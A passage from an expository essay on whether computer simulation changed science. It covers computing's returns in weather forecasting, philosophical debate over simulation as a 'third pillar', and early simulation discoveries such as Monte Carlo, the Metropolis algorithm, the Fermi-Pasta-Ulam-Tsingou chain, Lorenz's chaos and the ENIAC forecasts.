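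Thompson and colleagues rely more on experiments within the fields. For example, before buying a larger computer, NOAA lets a model run for longer than a real forecast would allow and checks whether the result improves. These trials are good evidence that computing helps, but because they hold everything else fixed, they can't show how much of a 45-year improvement came from computing.

In an experiment described in their appendix, the Rosetta@home project gave its protein-prediction program more computing and changed nothing else. For the hardest proteins, the results table shows a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 per tenfold increase in computing, while the accompanying text gives 3 percent. Both are well below the 6.7 points in the historical comparison. Much of the historical gain evidently came from new programs introduced alongside the bigger machines.

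Some of those programs would have been useless on older machines, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit between the programs and the machines. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson said that weather forecasters keep reworking their methods to use the extra power of faster machines, rather than just running old programs on them. His estimates are best read as the combined return to faster machines and the work of adapting to them.

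### The slowing of Moore's law

If steady gains need exponentially more computing, they depend on how fast the price of computing falls. Nordhaus found that costs halved about every two years up to 1980. At that pace, a fixed budget bought ten times as much computing after 6.6 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys now grows about 1.3-fold a year, at which rate a tenfold increase takes 8.8 years.

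This is a slowdown of about a third, though its size is uncertain. Official American figures showed chip prices falling much more slowly after the mid-2000s, but Byrne and colleagues argued that those figures may have substantially understated the decline.

Even a moderate slowdown matters for the most demanding simulations. Thompson and colleagues report that a global weather model with 1-kilometer cells, a common goal among forecasters, would need about 2,000 times as much computing power. On a fixed budget, gaining that much power would take 22 years at the old rate of improvement and 29 at the new one. Using more processors at once can shorten the wait for an answer, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the total amount of computation, which someone still has to pay for.

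Laboratories can also spend more, as many already have. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51 percent a year. When computing costs were halving every two years, sustaining that growth would have required NOAA to double its computing budget about every ten years. With the computing a dollar buys growing by only 30 percent a year, NOAA would have to double its budget in less than five years.

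## The case that simulation is a third kind of science

Economists who count papers and forecasters who measure errors treat the computer as a fast calculator. Others hold that simulation is a new method of science, alongside theory and experiment. A fast calculator answers questions that scientists already had, so its benefits should come early and shrink as they work through the backlog. A new method would also change which questions they ask, so its benefits could keep growing after the backlog was gone.

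### The third pillar

The claim spread largely through requests for money. In 1982 the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department sponsored a panel of fifteen scientists and engineers, chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax. Its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) warned that only two American universities had supercomputers. The panel wanted more research on software and algorithms, training, the development of faster computers, and a national network to give researchers access to supercomputers. It estimated that the country spent $20 million to $40 million a year on developing supercomputers, when a single new machine cost about $150 million to develop. The panel also wrote that perhaps the most significant use of scientific computing was "the discovery of new phenomena through numerical experimentation", rather than the solution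 of old problems.

Kenneth Wilson, a member of the panel, won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year. In 1987 he called computational science the "third paradigm" of discovery, according to a letter by Tony Hey of Microsoft Research in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Wilson studied the force that acts between quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Its equations have no exact solution, so he replaced continuous space and time with a lattice of points and calculated what happens as the spacing between them shrinks toward zero. For many questions, this was the only way to work out what the theory predicted.

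Wilson also had a practical interest in the matter. In a paper attached to the Lax report, he complained that most American scientists were "both ignorant and highly skeptical" of large-scale simulation, and he wanted a workstation on every professor's desk. *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* notes that the report later got credit for the National Science Foundation's supercomputer centers. Wilson directed the one at Cornell, according to The Scientist's *Industrial Giants Ask Researchers To Build Better Supercomputers*.

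By 2005 the phrase was standard in Washington. In *Computational Science* (2005), the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) called computational science the "third pillar" of scientific inquiry. It asked for long-term funding of national computing centers, shared stores of software and data, and a reorganization of universities and government research agencies. The committee complained that two decades of similar reports had achieved little. One reason it gave was that computing had no organized advocates, because it was used in every field without being the sole concern of any. The label may have appealed partly because calling computational science a pillar of science supported the case for giving it its own budget.

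Others used the label in the same way. The DOE Office of Science, part of the US Department of Energy, called computation a third pillar and concluded that computing power would increasingly limit many areas of science. The Council on Competitiveness described simulation as both "the third leg of science" and a path to competitive advantage. Even advocates were not all sure of the claim. In the same month as the PITAC report, the applied mathematician David Keyes began a talk with the question "Are we ready to call simulation 'science'?" (Keyes (2005), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, was speaking to an Energy Department program.)

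A funding motive doesn't make the claim false, but these reports give few reasons to believe it. PITAC argued that computers can study things too large, small, costly or dangerous for a laboratory, and that faster machines make more studies feasible. For example, simulating a thousand years of climate takes about four months if each year takes three hours, but more than eight years if each takes three days. This is a good argument for buying faster machines, but it doesn't show that simulation is a third kind of science, because it would apply equally if computers were only calculators.

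PITAC's leading example, the decoding of the human genome, was mainly data analysis, not simulation. Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, classed such work separately, as the "fourth paradigm" of data-intensive science. In Hey's account, Gray thought that scientists were "drowning in data" and needed better tools to store, search and display it. He asked computer scientists to build those tools and spent much of his last years building them himself. He liked working with astronomers because their data had "absolutely no commercial value", which left him free to experiment.

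### A practice between theory and experiment

Historians and philosophers have made a more careful case. The historian Peter Galison based his on the Monte Carlo method, which physicists used to design the first hydrogen bomb. The method estimates a quantity by averaging over many random samples. For example, if points are scattered at random over a square with a circle that just fits inside it, the share that lands in the circle will be close to π/4, so multiplying that share by four gives an estimate of π. With 10,000 points, the estimate will typically be off by 0.01 or 0.02, and one more correct digit takes about a hundred times as many points. The estimate therefore has a margin of error, like a measurement, even though π is a purely mathematical quantity.

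Galison argued that physicists soon stopped treating Monte Carlo as only a way to calculate and began to run experiments on the simulated world. Their work was like theory in that they handled no physical material, and like experiment in that they made repeated runs and analyzed the results statistically. He placed this work "at once nowhere and everywhere on the usual methodological map", in a passage that Frigg and Reiss quote in *The Philosophy of Simulation*.

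### Approximations that theory does not supply

The philosopher Eric Winsberg asks why anyone should believe the result of a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) sets out his argument under three headings: downward, motley and autonomous.

Simulation is "downward" because it usually starts from an accepted theory, such as the laws of fluid motion, and works down to a particular case. Winsberg calls it "motley" because the theory doesn't supply everything a program needs. Philosophers had mostly assumed otherwise, treating the step from theory to case as simple deduction that needed no defense. The cells of a weather model, for example, may be much larger than a cloud, so programmers add simplified rules for what clouds do inside a cell. Some additions contradict the theory. With "artificial viscosity", a program treats a fluid as far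 more viscous than it is, which spreads a shock wave over several cells so that the grid can represent it.

Scientists often can't tell from measurements whether a simulation's result is right, because they tend to use simulations where measurements are scarce. This is what Winsberg means by "autonomous". He concludes that trust in a simulation must rest partly on the track record of its techniques, which builds up over years of use, as it does for laboratory instruments. Philosophers of science, who had mostly studied how scientists test theories, had no ready account of this.

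Winsberg also doubts that scientists can fully separate verification from validation. The copper rod shows why. After two steps, the grid gave 25 °C for the end of the rod, while the exact solution was 26 °C. Suppose the real rod had no wrapping and its end had lost one degree to the air. A thermometer there would read 25 °C, matching the simulation even though the grid was too coarse and the equation left out heat loss to the air. The exact solution would reveal the grid's error in this case, but most simulations have no exact solution to check against.

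### Calculations nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys, another philosopher, starts with the people who have to rely on a simulation's result. In Durán's reconstruction, Humphreys argues that theories of scientific knowledge have always put human beings at the center, and some made the human senses the final authority. Computers now advance science by solving models that people cannot, but nobody can follow the whole calculation.

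Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the limits of human nature mean the person could never know them all. Many simulations are too long and too fast for anyone to know all these elements. Scientists therefore accept results that no one has fully checked, and Humphreys concludes that a theory of knowledge built around human abilities no longer fits science.

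Whether a calculation is opaque depends largely on which of its elements are relevant. The calculation behind Kendrew's 1959 map of myoglobin was far too long for a person to do, but every term had the same form and anyone could check a sample. If knowing the rule is enough, that calculation was not opaque. The argument is stronger for a simulated storm, because millions of cells affect one another and someone could know the rule for every cell and still not know why the storm turned north.

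Durán and Nico Formanek accept that simulations are opaque but deny that this undermines trust in them. They argue that scientists are justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time, and that scientists can judge this from tests, past performance and the competence of the people involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that software errors are not spread at random, so successful runs may reveal little about untried conditions. Nobody tests every path through a program, since even one with only 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion.

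### Old problems in a new setting

Frigg and Reiss agree that simulation is important new science, but they argue that it raises few if any new philosophical problems. In reply to Galison, they point out that scientists constantly study one thing to learn about another, as when they test mice to learn about people. Thought experiments and ordinary mathematical models also combine features of theory and experiment. A physical model made of the same material as the thing it represents is not always more trustworthy than a simulation, since a scale model of a uranium bomb will not explode if it is too small.

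They reply to Winsberg that pencil-and-paper models have the same three features. Physicists, for instance, have long treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, a useful simplification that no fundamental theory requires. Winsberg answered that simulation is novel because it has all three features at once.

Frigg and Reiss also deny that simulations relate to the world in a new way. They take a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. A formula describes the motion when the hinge is locked, but someone has to calculate it numerically when the hinge is free. The symbols for angle, position and momentum mean the same in both cases. If a mathematician found a formula for the free hinge, it would advance mathematics without changing how the model represents the pendulum.

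On this account, verification is purely mathematical, and validation raises the same questions for a simulation as for any other model. But Frigg and Reiss concede that when a model with an exact solution fails, its assumptions must be wrong, unless someone made a slip, whereas a simulation can fail because of its assumptions, its calculation or both. Even when a simulation succeeds, two errors may have canceled, as at the end of the copper rod. They consider this a version of an old puzzle about testing several assumptions together, though one that is new to scientific modeling, and they think Winsberg is probably right that simulators need their own ways of handling it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how different a problem must be to count as new.

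### Two legs or four

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi objected to counting pillars at all. In *Science Has Only Two Legs*, a 2010 editorial in Communications of the ACM, he argued that computation has always been part of both theory and experiment. Scientists need it to solve Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism for a particular case and to analyze measurements. In his view, only the scale has changed. For example, one detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produces 40 terabytes of raw data a second.

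Hey, who had co-edited a book on the fourth paradigm, replied that simulation lets scientists explore problems that experiments cannot reach, such as the formation of galaxies. He added that it requires special training in numerical methods and programming. Vardi answered that theory was mathematical long before it was computational, and that experimenters have always relied on statistics. He asked whether mathematics and statistics were legs of science too.

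Vardi's argument is stronger. Hey's point about training shows that computing is a specialty, like statistics, but not that it supplies a separate kind of evidence. Yet Vardi also wrote that climate science has nothing like Maxwell's equations. Its theory is a complex computational model that can be applied only by running it. If that is right, computers have changed what a scientific theory can be, as well as how quickly people can use one.

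### Learning from a simulation

A good test of the third-pillar claim is whether we can learn anything from a simulation that its equations did not already contain. Logically we can't, because the output follows from the program and its inputs, just as a theorem follows from its axioms. But the definition of π fixes its trillionth digit in the same way, and nobody could know that digit without calculating it.

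The philosopher Mark Bedau uses the term "weak emergence" for behavior that follows entirely from a system's parts but that nobody can predict without working through their interactions. In a 1971 model by the economist Thomas Schelling, squares of two colors on a chessboard each prefer some neighbors of their own color. Even mild preferences end in complete segregation, though no rule requires it. Physicists had a related problem before computers. John von Neumann observed that they performed many difficult experiments merely to establish facts that should have followed from theory. Humphreys thinks it doesn't help to say that scientists could have derived such results "in principle" if they could not do so in practice.

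Some surprises can still come only from the physical world. Running the simulation more times would never reveal that the unwrapped copper rod loses heat to the air, but a thermometer would show it quickly. Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues (2021) predict in *Simulation Intelligence* that merging simulation with AI will produce a new generation of scientific methods, but they too concede that simulators "simulate only what they are programmed to simulate".

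A program can also produce results that do not follow from the original equations, as happened with the simulated rod when the time step was too long. Approximations can therefore create what looks like a new phenomenon, and scientists need a finer grid, an exact solution or a measurement to check whether it is real.

So simulation, unlike experiment, is not an independent source of evidence about the world, but it could still change which questions scientists ask. Frigg and Reiss, the strongest critics of its philosophical novelty, note that scientists design most models around mathematics they already know how to handle, and that computers widen the choice of models. Schelling's rules, for example, are of little use unless someone can work out their consequences. To the extent that researchers used computers to try out ideas of this kind, their potential gains were not limited by the backlog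 of old problems.

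## Did computers discover anything new?

Several early computer runs surprised the people who made them, which suggests that scientists did more with computers than work through a backlog. Other scientists took from a few months to almost forty years to accept or use the results.

### Random sampling

The Monte Carlo method began with a card game. In remarks that Eckhardt (1987) quotes, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled playing solitaire in 1946 while recovering from an illness. He tried and failed to calculate the chance of winning, then wondered whether he could instead lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins.

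If, for example, the true chance of winning is 30 percent, the typical error after *N* games is √(0.3 × 0.7 / *N*), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 games, 0.46 for 10,000 and 0.046 for a million. The error shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√*N*, but the formula is the same however complicated the game is. A grid quickly becomes too large to compute as coordinates are added. With ten values for each coordinate, a grid for one particle in a room has 1,000 points, and a grid for 224 disks on a table, with two coordinates each, has 10⁴⁴⁸.

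Ulam thought at once of neutrons. A neutron passing through uranium may bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by it, or split it and release more neutrons. Physicists could estimate the probability of each event but not the outcome of thousands in succession. In March 1947 John von Neumann proposed following 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each, using random numbers to determine each outcome. He estimated that ENIAC would take about five hours.

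Haigh, Priestley and Rope reconstruct how the program was coded and run in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*. Von Neumann's wife Klara, who had little formal training in mathematics, seems to have done most of the coding. She and the physicist Nicholas Metropolis ran the program in April and May 1948. In ten days, with the machine working about half the time, they completed seven problems and punched more than 20,000 cards. A second series that autumn produced about 100,000 cards, but Metropolis later found an error that meant repeating one of the problems.

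These runs answered questions that physicists already had, as the latent-demand view would predict. Fermi had already invented a rudimentary version of sampling in the 1930s, but *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) reports that it got no recognition without computers to run it.

### The Metropolis algorithm

In 1953 Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues introduced a new method in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* for calculating the pressure of a substance from the behavior of its molecules, and tested it on 224 rigid disks. Placing the disks at random would not work, because in a crowded box some would nearly always overlap and make the sample useless. Their program instead moved repeatedly from one arrangement to a similar one, visiting each in proportion to its probability.

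A system with only two states shows how the rule works. State B has more energy than state A and is one third as probable. At each step the program proposes a move to the other state. It always accepts a move to lower energy. It accepts a move to higher energy with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the increase in energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. For the move from A to B, that probability is one third. If the program rejects the move, it stays in the same state and counts that state again.

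Imagine 324 copies of the system, all starting in A. On average they move as follows:

| Step | In A | In B | Next moves from A to B | Next moves from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 0 | 108 | 0 |
| 1 | 216 | 108 | 72 | 108 |
| 2 | 252 | 72 | 84 | 72 |
| 3 | 240 | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| 4 | 244 | 80 | 81⅓ | 80 |
| Balance | 243 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The numbers settle at three to one, the correct ratio, because at that point equal numbers move each way. The method has to count a state again after a rejected move. Otherwise, a single copy would record A, B, A, B and so on, giving the two states equal weight.

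The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the program doesn't have to add up the weights of all possible states, which would be infeasible for 224 disks. For rigid disks, the program simply shifts one disk slightly and puts it back if it overlaps another. Moving every disk once took about three minutes on MANIAC, the new Los Alamos computer, and each point on the pressure curve took four or five hours.

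The algorithm carries Metropolis's name because he was its first listed author. Fifty years later, Marshall Rosenbluth said that he and his wife Arianna had done all the work, after a crucial suggestion from Edward Teller, and that Metropolis had only provided computer time. Gubernatis (2005), in *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, reports this account and adds that Arianna Rosenbluth wrote the code.

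### The delay in statistics

In hindsight, the method had an obvious use outside physics. Bayesian statisticians begin with a probability for each possible value of an unknown quantity and revise these probabilities using data. They can usually compare the probabilities of two values easily, but calculating an average requires a sum over every possible value, which is often impossible. The method avoids this sum because it needs only the ratios between probabilities.

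In 1970 the statistician W. K. Hastings generalized the algorithm for statistical use. His paper included an early version of the Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed, but readers overlooked it. Stuart and Donald Geman named the sampler in 1984, in work on restoring blurred images. In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith persuaded mainstream statisticians to use it by showing that it was easy to apply to their ordinary problems. Early the next year a conference at Ohio State University had three days of talks on such methods.

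Robert and Casella partly blame the computers of the time, along with statisticians' unfamiliarity with the mathematics and their doubts that the method was practical. Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, think there was a deeper reason. Physicists had used the algorithm on huge numbers of identical particles, while a typical statistical problem has a modest number of unknowns of different kinds, and its formula is often too awkward to evaluate even once. Someone had to see that adding extra unknowns could make the problem easier. With incomplete survey data, for example, a program can guess the missing answers, estimate the quantities of interest as if the guesses were real, use those estimates to make new guesses, and repeat.

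Tanner and Wong have a stake in this explanation, since they published that technique in 1987, but they make a good point about hardware. By 1987 research departments had their own workstations, which staff could leave running overnight at almost no cost. Leading Bayesians were still using other methods, with reported successes on problems of up to six dimensions, while the 1953 calculation had 448. Cheap desktop computers probably explain the method's rapid spread after 1990 better than its slow start.

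### A chain that returned to its starting state

Fermi, Ulam and the physicist John Pasta used MANIAC to study how a vibrating solid comes to equilibrium. Lepri, Livi and Ruffo (2023), in *1953*, date the plan to the summer of 1952 and the first calculations to the following summer. The model was a row of up to 64 masses, joined by springs and fixed at both ends. In Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, one version of the equation is

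acceleration of mass *n* = (xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁) + α[(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²]

where xₙ is how far mass *n* has moved from its resting place. The first part describes ordinary springs, which pull in proportion to their stretch. The second makes the springs slightly irregular. If the spring on one side stretches by 0.10 and the spring on the other by 0.06, and α is one quarter, the first part comes to 0.04 and the second adds only 0.0016.

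With ordinary springs, a chain that starts in the shape of a single arch will vibrate in that shape forever. Physicists call such a pattern a mode, and a chain of 32 masses has 32 of them. Fermi and colleagues expected the small extra term to spread energy from the first mode until all the modes shared it equally, as statistical mechanics predicts for a system in equilibrium. They wanted to measure how long this would take.

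At first the energy spread to the second mode, then the third. Then the spreading stopped, and only the first few modes went on trading energy among themselves. After nearly 30,000 time steps, or about 160 swings of the chain, the first mode had almost all its energy back. The report says that mode's energy returned to within 1 percent of its starting value, while American Scientist (2009) gives 97 percent. *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady* (Dauxois, 2008) says the team found the return only because someone forgot to stop the machine.

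Two checks gave reason to trust the results. The total energy stayed constant, as it should, and test runs with ordinary springs were still correct to about 1 percent after 10,000 steps.

Mary Tsingou, one of MANIAC's first two programmers, coded the problem and ran it. The report's front page credits her with working on the problem but not with writing the report, and for decades physicists named the problem after the three men alone. Dauxois tracked her down in Los Alamos and proposed adding her name, which many physicists now do.

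Some physicists suspected that the runs were too short and that the energy would spread out if the computer kept going. Tsingou, by then Mary Menzel, and James Tuck answered them in 1972 with much longer simulations, in which the chain came even closer to its starting state on a far longer cycle. (They had done the calculations in 1961, according to *Dispersive Fractalization in Linear and Nonlinear Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Lattices* (2020).)

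Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal studied the puzzle by treating the chain as a continuous string, which led them to an equation that Diederik Korteweg and Gustav de Vries had published in 1895 to describe a solitary wave in a canal. They could not solve it in general, so they simulated it. In 1965 they reported that a smooth starting wave breaks up into separate pulses, which they called solitons. The pulses pass through one another, keep their shapes and later recombine into almost the original wave. The simulation led to an exact method for solving the equation, which mathematicians could prove on paper and which Kruskal and three colleagues published in 1967.

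Finding the return by hand would have taken Nordhaus's standard person nearly 40 years of full-time work. The calculation covers 32 masses over 30,000 time steps, with about six additions and three multiplications per mass at each step. A mathematician might have reached solitons directly, since the equation was in print, but for 60 years nobody had much reason to look. Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have known of a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov announced in 1954, which implies that many systems close to exactly solvable ones never spread their energy evenly. Mathematicians did not show until the 2000s that the theorem generally covers this chain.

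The discovery also took some luck. According to American Scientist, the chain would have behaved as Fermi expected if the starting push had been stronger or the springs more irregular. Even the weakly driven chain seems to reach equilibrium eventually, so Fermi was wrong mostly about how long that takes. Lepri and colleagues explain that its motion stays very close, for a very long time, to that of a chain with an exact solution, which Morikazu Toda found in 1967.

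### The freezing of hard spheres

Another Los Alamos problem concerned a box of perfectly rigid balls that have no effect on one another until they touch. When the box is nearly empty, the balls move like a gas, and when it is as full as possible, they must sit in a regular lattice. Physicists knew the problem well but could not agree on whether there was a sharp freezing point in between. The chemist Berni Alder told EarthSky, a science news site, that the puzzle was whether a solid could form without any forces to hold it together.

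John Kirkwood of Caltech had predicted that the balls would freeze, but *The Evolution of Multicomponent Systems at High Pressures* points out that his theory extended an assumption about thin gases to dense fluids. With no forces at work, the balls should favor whichever state allows more arrangements. In a crowded box that is the lattice, because each ball in it has a little room to rattle, while disordered balls jam against each other. The prediction also seemed backwards, since most people would guess that the disordered state allows more arrangements.

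The first computer evidence was misleading. Metropolis and colleagues reported no sign of a phase transition in their 1953 paper on disks. Disks do solidify, passing through an unusual intermediate phase that Hoover and Hoover describe in *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps* (2020). Gubernatis says that MANIAC was not quite powerful enough for the problem. Early calculations on spheres also missed the transition, and Kirkwood and others suspected that the Monte Carlo method was at fault, according to *From fifty years ago, the birth of modern liquid-state science* (2016).

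Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the Livermore laboratory in California, therefore tried molecular dynamics instead, which calculates the path of every ball from one collision to the next. William Wood and Jack Jacobson, at Los Alamos, kept using Monte Carlo, and the two groups compared results. In the autumn of 1956, scientists at a meeting in Seattle voted on whether the freezing point existed and split evenly. The physicist George Uhlenbeck called for a show of hands at another meeting the following January, and the vote was even again. By mid-August both groups had results in favor of freezing. Wood and Jacobson (1957), in *Preliminary Results from a Recalculation of the Monte Carlo Equation of State*, wrote that their results "strongly suggested" it, and Alder and Wainwright wrote that theirs "strongly indicated" it.

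The agreement between the two methods mattered because no exact solution or experiment existed to check them against, and they were unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Experimenters first saw the transition in 1986, in tiny particles suspended in a liquid, according to *Hard Spheres* (2009). *The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state in simulations of monodisperse, hard-sphere colloids* (2024) accepts that the transition is real, but found no published simulation in which hard spheres of equal size separated by themselves into fluid and crystal.

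Kirkwood reached the answer by hand before anyone reached it by computer, so this was not a discovery in the same sense as the returning chain. But experts were still evenly divided over his theory, and computer calculations settled the question within months.

### Lorenz's rounded number

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, wanted to re-examine part of a run of his simplified weather model. He restarted the run midway, typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so where the original run had 0.506127, he typed 0.506. The new weather followed the old for a while, then diverged until the two bore no resemblance. Lorenz first suspected a faulty vacuum tube, then realized that the rounding had caused the difference.

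The same thing happens with a much simpler rule. Double a number and, if the result is 1 or more, drop the whole-number part. Starting from Lorenz's two numbers gives:

| Step | From 0.506127 | From 0.506 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.506127 | 0.506000 | 0.000127 |
| 4 | 0.098032 | 0.096000 | 0.002032 |
| 8 | 0.568512 | 0.536000 | 0.032512 |
| 10 | 0.274048 | 0.144000 | 0.130048 |
| 12 | 0.096192 | 0.576000 | 0.479808 |

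Nothing here is random, but the gap doubles at every step until it is about as large as the numbers themselves. Mathematicians call this central feature of chaos sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately lets us predict only ten more steps, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. The atmosphere has the same sensitivity, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather in detail.

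Lorenz published a model with just three equations in 1963. Few people outside meteorology noticed it for about a decade, and mathematicians and physicists took up the subject widely only in the mid-1970s. Henri Poincaré had explained early in the century that tiny causes could have large effects, and had even used the weather as an example, but he had no way to follow such a system for thousands of steps and see the shape of its motion. Warwick Tucker needed a computer to prove, in 1999, that Lorenz's equations really do behave as the simulation suggested.

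Around the same time as Lorenz, the astronomers Michel Hénon and Carl Heiles simulated the orbit of a star in a galaxy. The orbits were regular at low energy, but more of them became chaotic as the energy rose. According to American Scientist, their equations are equivalent to a Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain with three masses, which helps explain why Fermi's chain had stayed so regular at a low starting energy.

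### Acceptance and selection

The dates of acceptance below are matters of judgment, since no one took a final vote.

| Result | First run | Sign of acceptance | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing of hard spheres | 1957 | Two methods agree, 1957 | Less than 1 |
| Solitons, from the returning chain | 1953 | Zabusky and Kruskal, 1965 | 12 |
| Sensitive dependence | 1961 | Wide interest, mid-1970s | About 14 |
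| The return of the chain itself | 1953 | Tuck and Menzel, 1972 | 19 |
| Metropolis algorithm in statistics | 1953 | Gelfand and Smith, 1990 | 37 |

Experts accepted results fastest when they were already arguing about the question. Acceptance took more than a decade when a run raised a question that few people had asked, or when a method had to cross into another field. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense, because experts are more likely to notice a result that bears on a problem they already want to solve than one they didn't expect.

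Historians and physicists like to tell these stories, but they are weak evidence of how often simulations led to discoveries. In Aldighieri and Malpassi's data, simulations were rare and computer papers were no more disruptive than others. A list of famous successes also leaves out simulations that misled people and were never corrected. The 1953 paper on disks might have been one of them if Kirkwood's prediction had not kept others looking.

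Paper counts err in the opposite direction, by leaving out some discoveries. Fermi died before the group could prepare the work on the chain for a journal, and it circulated as a laboratory report until 1965, when it appeared in his collected papers. A database of journal articles from the 1950s would not contain it.

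## How long did weather prediction take to become useful?

Weather forecasting is the best-measured case of computers changing a science. Every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather, and the US weather service began scoring its charts in 1947 with a method it still used decades later. According to those scores, computers took about eight years to improve forecasts of winds high above the ground, and longer to improve forecasts of surface weather.

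### Richardson's calculation

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes argued that forecasting the weather with physics required an accurate picture of the current atmosphere and accurate laws for how one state leads to the next. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War, using charts for the morning of 20 May 1910. He calculated that the pressure at one place would change by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, which is about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure (about 1,013 hPa).

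Richardson's arithmetic was correct, according to *Richardson's Forecast* (Lynch, 2004). The problem was his wind data. Pressure at the ground rises when more air flows into the column above it than flows out, and that surplus is a small difference between two large flows. In Lynch's example, if air enters one side of a square 15 kilometers wide 1 meter per second faster than it leaves the other, the pressure doubles in about four hours. The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had shown in 1904 that nobody could measure winds accurately enough for this calculation, and he concluded that weather forecasting was immoral.

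In the atmosphere, excess air in one place immediately pushes outward, so pressure rises and falls as fast-moving gravity waves pass. Richardson's wind and pressure readings did not balance each other, which put large false waves into his data. He then assumed that the rate of pressure change at a single instant would last for six hours, although changes caused by such waves reverse much sooner.

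Forecasters could solve this problem either by adjusting the starting data until wind and pressure balanced or by changing the equations so that gravity waves could not occur. Richardson's book had a short chapter on smoothing the data, but he did not smooth the data for his own forecast. Modern forecasts use nearly the equations he chose, with balanced data and short time steps.

Weather prediction is an imperfect example of latent demand for computing, because a fast machine in 1922 would only have produced Lewis Fry Richardson's absurd forecast sooner. Forecasters also needed a better theory of large-scale weather and regular balloon measurements, both of which arrived between his attempt and ENIAC.

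### Charney's equations and the ENIAC forecasts

John von Neumann chose weather as a major problem for the computer he was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and recruited the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead the work. In 1948 Charney published a simplified set of equations that left out gravity waves. This removed Richardson's false waves and greatly reduced the computing required.

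The saving came from taking longer time steps. A wave should cross no more than about one grid cell per step, so the fastest wave limits the step for the whole calculation, even if it hardly affects the weather. Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*, gave a speed of up to 240 meters per second for the fastest signals in a simple model that kept gravity waves. At that speed, a signal would cross one of the smaller cells on ENIAC's grid, 494 kilometers wide, in 34 minutes. Charney's team used a model without gravity waves and found that it stayed stable even with three-hour steps.

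The team simplified further by treating the atmosphere as a single layer at the height where the pressure is 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 kilometers up, with about half the air above it. In the model's one equation, the spin of a parcel of air, including the spin from the Earth's rotation, stays the same as the parcel moves. Such a model can move existing weather systems but cannot create a storm.

In March 1950, five meteorologists went to Maryland to use the ENIAC computer and worked for 33 days and nights, with only brief interruptions. Their grid had 19 by 16 points. ENIAC could hold so few numbers that each time step required fourteen operations with punched cards, and the team used about 100,000 cards in all. They produced four 24-hour forecasts, starting from weather maps of early 1949. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the machine could just keep pace with the weather. Two years later,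 von Neumann's own computer did the same job in five minutes. Lynch and Lynch (2008), in *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, repeated one of the forecasts on a Nokia mobile phone in less than a second.

### Testing the first forecasts

Charney's team judged its results by eye. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, reran the same method and scored it against a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by running a modern forecasting system over old observations. He compared each forecast with the assumption that the weather would not change.

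One of his measures was the S1 score, which tests whether a chart has the right slopes. Wind follows the slope of the pressure field, so slopes matter more to forecasters than heights. The score is

S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in the slopes) / (sum of the larger of the forecast and observed slopes)

If the 500 hPa level actually rises by 60 meters between one pair of stations and 40 between another, and the forecast rises are 50 and 60, the errors are 10 and 20 meters. The larger of the actual and forecast rises is 60 meters for each pair, so S1 is 100 × 30/120, or 25. Lower scores are better, and Shuman describes a chart with a score of 20 as virtually perfect and one with a score of 70 as worthless.

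The table gives Lynch's results. The number after each slash is for a forecast of no change. The middle column, calculated from his figures, shows the typical error after subtracting the average error over the whole map.

| Forecast | Typical height error (m) | Same, average error removed (m) | S1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 61 / 62 |
| 2 | 99 / 115 | 94 / 115 | 46 / 63 |
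| 3 | 93 / 89 | 86 / 87 | 46 / 58 |
| 4 | 82 / 81 | 72 / 81 | 39 / 50 |

A forecast of no change had a smaller typical height error than the computer forecast in three of the four cases. In all four, the computer forecast did better on S1, which measures errors in slope, though the first case was nearly a tie. The two measures give different results mainly because the computer forecasts put the whole map too high or too low, which makes the heights wrong but doesn't affect the slopes. Lynch found that a slightly different form of the equation, which the team might have used, would have given smaller height errors than a forecast of no change in three cases.

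Richardson lived to see the results and asked his wife Dorothy to compare the published maps. She thought the computer's forecasts were only slightly better on average, which seems fair. Each forecast also took a day to compute, too long to be useful in practice.

### The move into daily forecasting

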